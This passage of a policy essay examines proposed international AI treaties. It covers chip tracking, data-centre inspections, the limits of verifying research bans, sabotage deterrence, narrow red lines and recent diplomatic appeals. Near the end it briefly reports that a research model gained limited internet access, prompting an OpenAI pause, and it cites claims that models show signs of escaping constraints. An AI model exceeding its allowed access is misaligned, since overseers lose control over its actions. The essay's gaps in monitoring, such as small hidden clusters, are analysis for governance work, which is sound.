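The draft's inspectors would mainly monitor chips. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which cost about $500,000 together in 2025, would have to be in a declared facility within 120 days. A hidden group of exactly 16 would need about a week to perform 10²² operations but two years to reach 10²⁴, so it would be little use for building a forbidden model.

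New chips would be fairly easy to track. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced processors, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print them. But China is developing its own supply chain, which its government would have to open to inspectors.

Katzke and Futerman think verification could rely heavily on satellites, because a project to build superintelligence would need enormous data centres. But satellite images can't show whether a data centre is training a new model or running an existing one. Scher and colleagues would therefore put inspectors and cameras inside data centres, with sensors to measure electricity use and network traffic. Training requires chips to exchange far more data than running a finished model does, so slowing the connections between them could also make large-scale training impractical.

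Inspectors inside data centres might learn military secrets. This problem has defeated many earlier agreements. Katzke and Futerman think states could largely avoid it by keeping military AI away from the computers used to train the largest models. The draft instead allows lighter inspections at sensitive sites. This might reassure armies, but it would give a government that wanted to cheat a good reason to do so at a military base.

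In *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, Fujimoto and Benz (2026) see another difficulty, which is that nuclear inspectors rely on physical measurements, but no comparable test can show in advance that an AI system is dangerous. Under the treaty on intermediate-range missiles, for example, inspectors used neutron detectors to tell a banned Soviet missile from a legal one that looked the same from the outside. The draft partly avoids the need for such a test for AI by limiting the amount of training, which leaves physical traces, instead of asking inspectors to judge each model.

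Research leaves fewer traces, and Scher called verifying the research ban one of the plan's weak points. He and his colleagues estimate that the leading companies employ about 5,000 technical researchers. They propose interviewing such researchers, placing auditors in some organisations and offering asylum to whistleblowers. These measures might expose a large secret programme, but a few people testing a new approach on ordinary computers could easily escape notice.

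Under the draft, the United States or China could also block a surprise inspection of a suspected secret site on its own territory, because such inspections require consensus on the executive council and the two countries are its only initial members. An earlier version, If Anyone Builds It's *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, had a council of 15 that approved these inspections by majority vote. The newer rule is probably easier for the two countries to accept, but it gives each of them a veto like the one the Baruch Plan tried to remove in 1946.

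The draft concentrates on training because, in August 2025, Scher and colleagues thought existing models were safe enough for people to keep using. That assumption also looks outdated, because if Miotti's account of Mythos is right, simply running a model can now be dangerous. Monitoring what people do with models would be more intrusive than monitoring training, and Scher and colleagues warn that it may become impossible if governments wait too long.

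### What members would get in return

The draft's main incentive to join is that members could own, buy and make AI chips under supervision, while exporters would normally refuse to sell them to non-members. The Non-Proliferation Treaty similarly offered civilian nuclear technology in return for inspections. But many countries can already buy AI chips, so joining would mostly let them keep the access they have, and the draft contains no scheme for sharing the profits from AI.

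Smaller countries would also have little say. The earlier version had ten elected seats on its council, but under the newer one the United States and China could change the limits without anyone else's agreement. Scher and colleagues suggest that countries pool resources before the agreement takes effect, so that they can benefit from AI without fully independent programmes, but don't explain who would pay.

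For the United States and China, the two leaders in AI, the main benefit is protection from each other's mistakes and ambitions. The bargain is uneven, because the United States would give up its lead and China would no longer need to catch up. American negotiators might want something in return, and the draft doesn't suggest what.

The draft makes leaving much harder than the landmine treaty does. A departing state would have to give 12 months' notice and surrender or destroy its large groups of AI chips. If it then tried to build superintelligence, the remaining members could sabotage or bomb its facilities, and they promise not to treat such attacks on one another as aggression. These rules might deter a small country from leaving, but it's hard to imagine anyone enforcing them against a nuclear power. They could also deter governments from joining, since cautious governments prefer agreements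 they can leave.

### The threat of sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that states could restrain each other without a treaty. If one country came close to dominating the others through AI, it would threaten their survival, so they would sabotage its project with cyberattacks or, if necessary, missiles. Expecting this, each country would hold back. The paper calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

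The comparison with the Cold War is doubtful. Nuclear deterrence relies on the threat of retaliation for an attack that everyone can see. Sabotage would have to come before the danger appeared, so rivals would need to notice the project in time and guess how much progress was too much. Fujimoto and Benz describe the lack of any agreed test for dangerous AI, and without one such guesses are unreliable. Katzke and Futerman also warn that a country might attack in the mistaken belief that it could keep the war limited.

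States have attacked weapons programmes before. Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear facilities in June 2025, but Iran had no nuclear weapons with which to respond. An attack on American or Chinese data centres would be far riskier, so a threat to carry one out may not be believable. The threat would be clearer if states had already agreed on what they forbade, which is one reason Scher and colleagues put it in a treaty.

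### Narrow red lines

Other proposals would forbid a few uses or abilities of AI and leave the rest legal, much as the blinding-laser protocol did with other lasers. The table below compares some of these narrow bans with a ban on superintelligence and a limit on training. The ratings are rough judgments.

| Candidate limit | Cost to the leading states | Could a rival check it? | Main risk it addresses |
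|---|---|---|---|
| Humans decide on any use of nuclear weapons | Very low | Hardly | Accidental nuclear war |
| No AI help with making biological weapons | Low, because the weapons are already illegal | Partly, by testing public models | Terrorism and other misuse |
| Advance notice of large training runs | Low, apart from some lost secrecy | Partly | Alarm at a rival's sudden progress |
| No first use of AI cyberattacks on power grids, banks or hospitals | Moderate, and higher in wartime | Only after an attack, and often not with certainty | Escalation |
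| No superintelligence, but no limit on training | Low today | No | Loss of control |
| A low limit on training | Very high | Probably, with inspectors on site | Loss of control |

The limit on AI in nuclear decisions, which Biden and Xi accepted in 2024, requires states to give up the least. Neither it nor the limits on cyberattacks and biological weapons address an AI system that escapes human control, except by closing off some of the ways such a system could do harm. Only the limit on training addresses loss of control in a way that a rival could check, and it requires states to give up by far the most.

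The limit on biological weapons comes closest to being important while requiring states to give up little. Neither Washington nor Beijing has much to gain from helping terrorists start an epidemic. Scher and colleagues suggest that the two governments agree on standards for testing whether models could help with such weapons, and for releasing models that anyone can download. The release standards would require China to give up more, because many Chinese companies compete by giving their models away.

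Red lines may still help to prepare for stricter limits. Scher and colleagues outline one possible path, which starts with joint declarations, followed by hotlines and notices of large training runs. Governments would then negotiate limits while testing ways to verify them. Fujimoto and Benz also think it may be too early for AI arms control, and recommend making military AI more transparent in the meantime. Limits on gas also developed in stages, but this took almost 70 years, and governments may not have that long with AI.

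### Appeals and declarations

In September 2025, more than 200 public figures, including several Nobel Prize winners, called on governments to agree on international red lines for AI by the end of 2026. A month later, another appeal called for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that developers could build it safely and the public strongly supported building it. Miotti says the second appeal's supporters include Susan Rice, a national security adviser under Obama; Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Trump; and Admiral Mike Mullen, once the highest-ranking American officer. He adds that more than 150 lawmakers in Britain and Canada have called for binding limits.

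The range of supporters is impressive, but none of these three held office when they signed, and they risked little by signing. The 14 retired American generals who in 1996 urged Clinton to seek a landmine ban had similar prestige, but the United States never joined the treaty. Miotti himself admits there is "minimal appetite in Washington" for international cooperation.

The American and Chinese governments took a small step when Trump received Xi in September 2026. They agreed to hold talks on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for communicating about serious incidents. The White House named the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", but that is the term Trump prefers for AI in general, so the name doesn't mean the talks focus on superintelligence. According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), the White House said Xi had agreed to use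 the term. The Chinese version, reproduced in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), uses "AI" throughout.

Neither version mentions any limit on what the two countries may build. Berkowitz (2026) notes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was also unclear which incidents would be serious enough for the new channel, or what each side would have to tell the other. The second stage of Scher and colleagues' plan includes a hotline of this kind, so the agreement is a start, but either country can stay silent.

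The two governments described the talks differently afterwards. China called dialogue with the United States an "important pathway" for advancing AI, according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026). The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reports that within a week of the summit, Trump had rejected those calls and announced a voluntary accord with the leaders of six American technology companies. Even so, the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said in November that the dialogue had begun, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026).

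Chinese official language has become more alarmed. In November 2026 an essay in Qiushi, the Communist Party's theoretical journal, warned that the most advanced models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that a sudden explosion in AI's abilities could threaten human survival. If Chinese leaders believe this, they may be coming to accept the argument that superintelligence has negative value. But a country behind in the AI race also has a competitive reason to want everyone to slow down.

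On 9 November six countries, including France and Canada, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security with ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026) reports that the signatories promised to share warnings about serious incidents and to allow outside testing "where appropriate". They set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States and China again did not sign, nor did Google or Meta. The commitments were so weak that they could hardly have threatened American or Chinese military power, so the two countries probably stayed out more because they dislike outside rules, or French leadership, than because they value AI.

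Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026) reports that two weeks later the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, called on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight. He was asking governments to start this work five weeks before the deadline in the red lines appeal.

### Commitments that cost something

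Some companies have accepted real losses. OpenAI reports in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. Eleven days matter when competitors are moving fast, so the pause shows that a leading developer will sometimes put safety ahead of speed. But OpenAI chose when to stop and restart, and it was responding to a specific failure. Anthropic also presumably lost revenue by withholding Mythos, though it kept the model.

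The American government has also hurt its own industry. When Anthropic released Fable 5, a scaled-back version of Mythos, the Trump administration used export controls to bar foreign nationals from using either model. According to Miotti, this forced Anthropic to disable both. Washington was evidently willing to override a leading company's commercial interests within months of deciding that a model was dangerous. But it was trying to keep a powerful capability away from foreigners, as we would expect of a government that values the capability highly.

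Neither the United States nor China has yet accepted an international limit on training, opened a data centre to the other's inspectors or promised advance notice of its largest training runs. Advance notice would be the most informative next step. It would be a much smaller sacrifice than a limit on training, but each government would have to reveal something it would rather keep secret.
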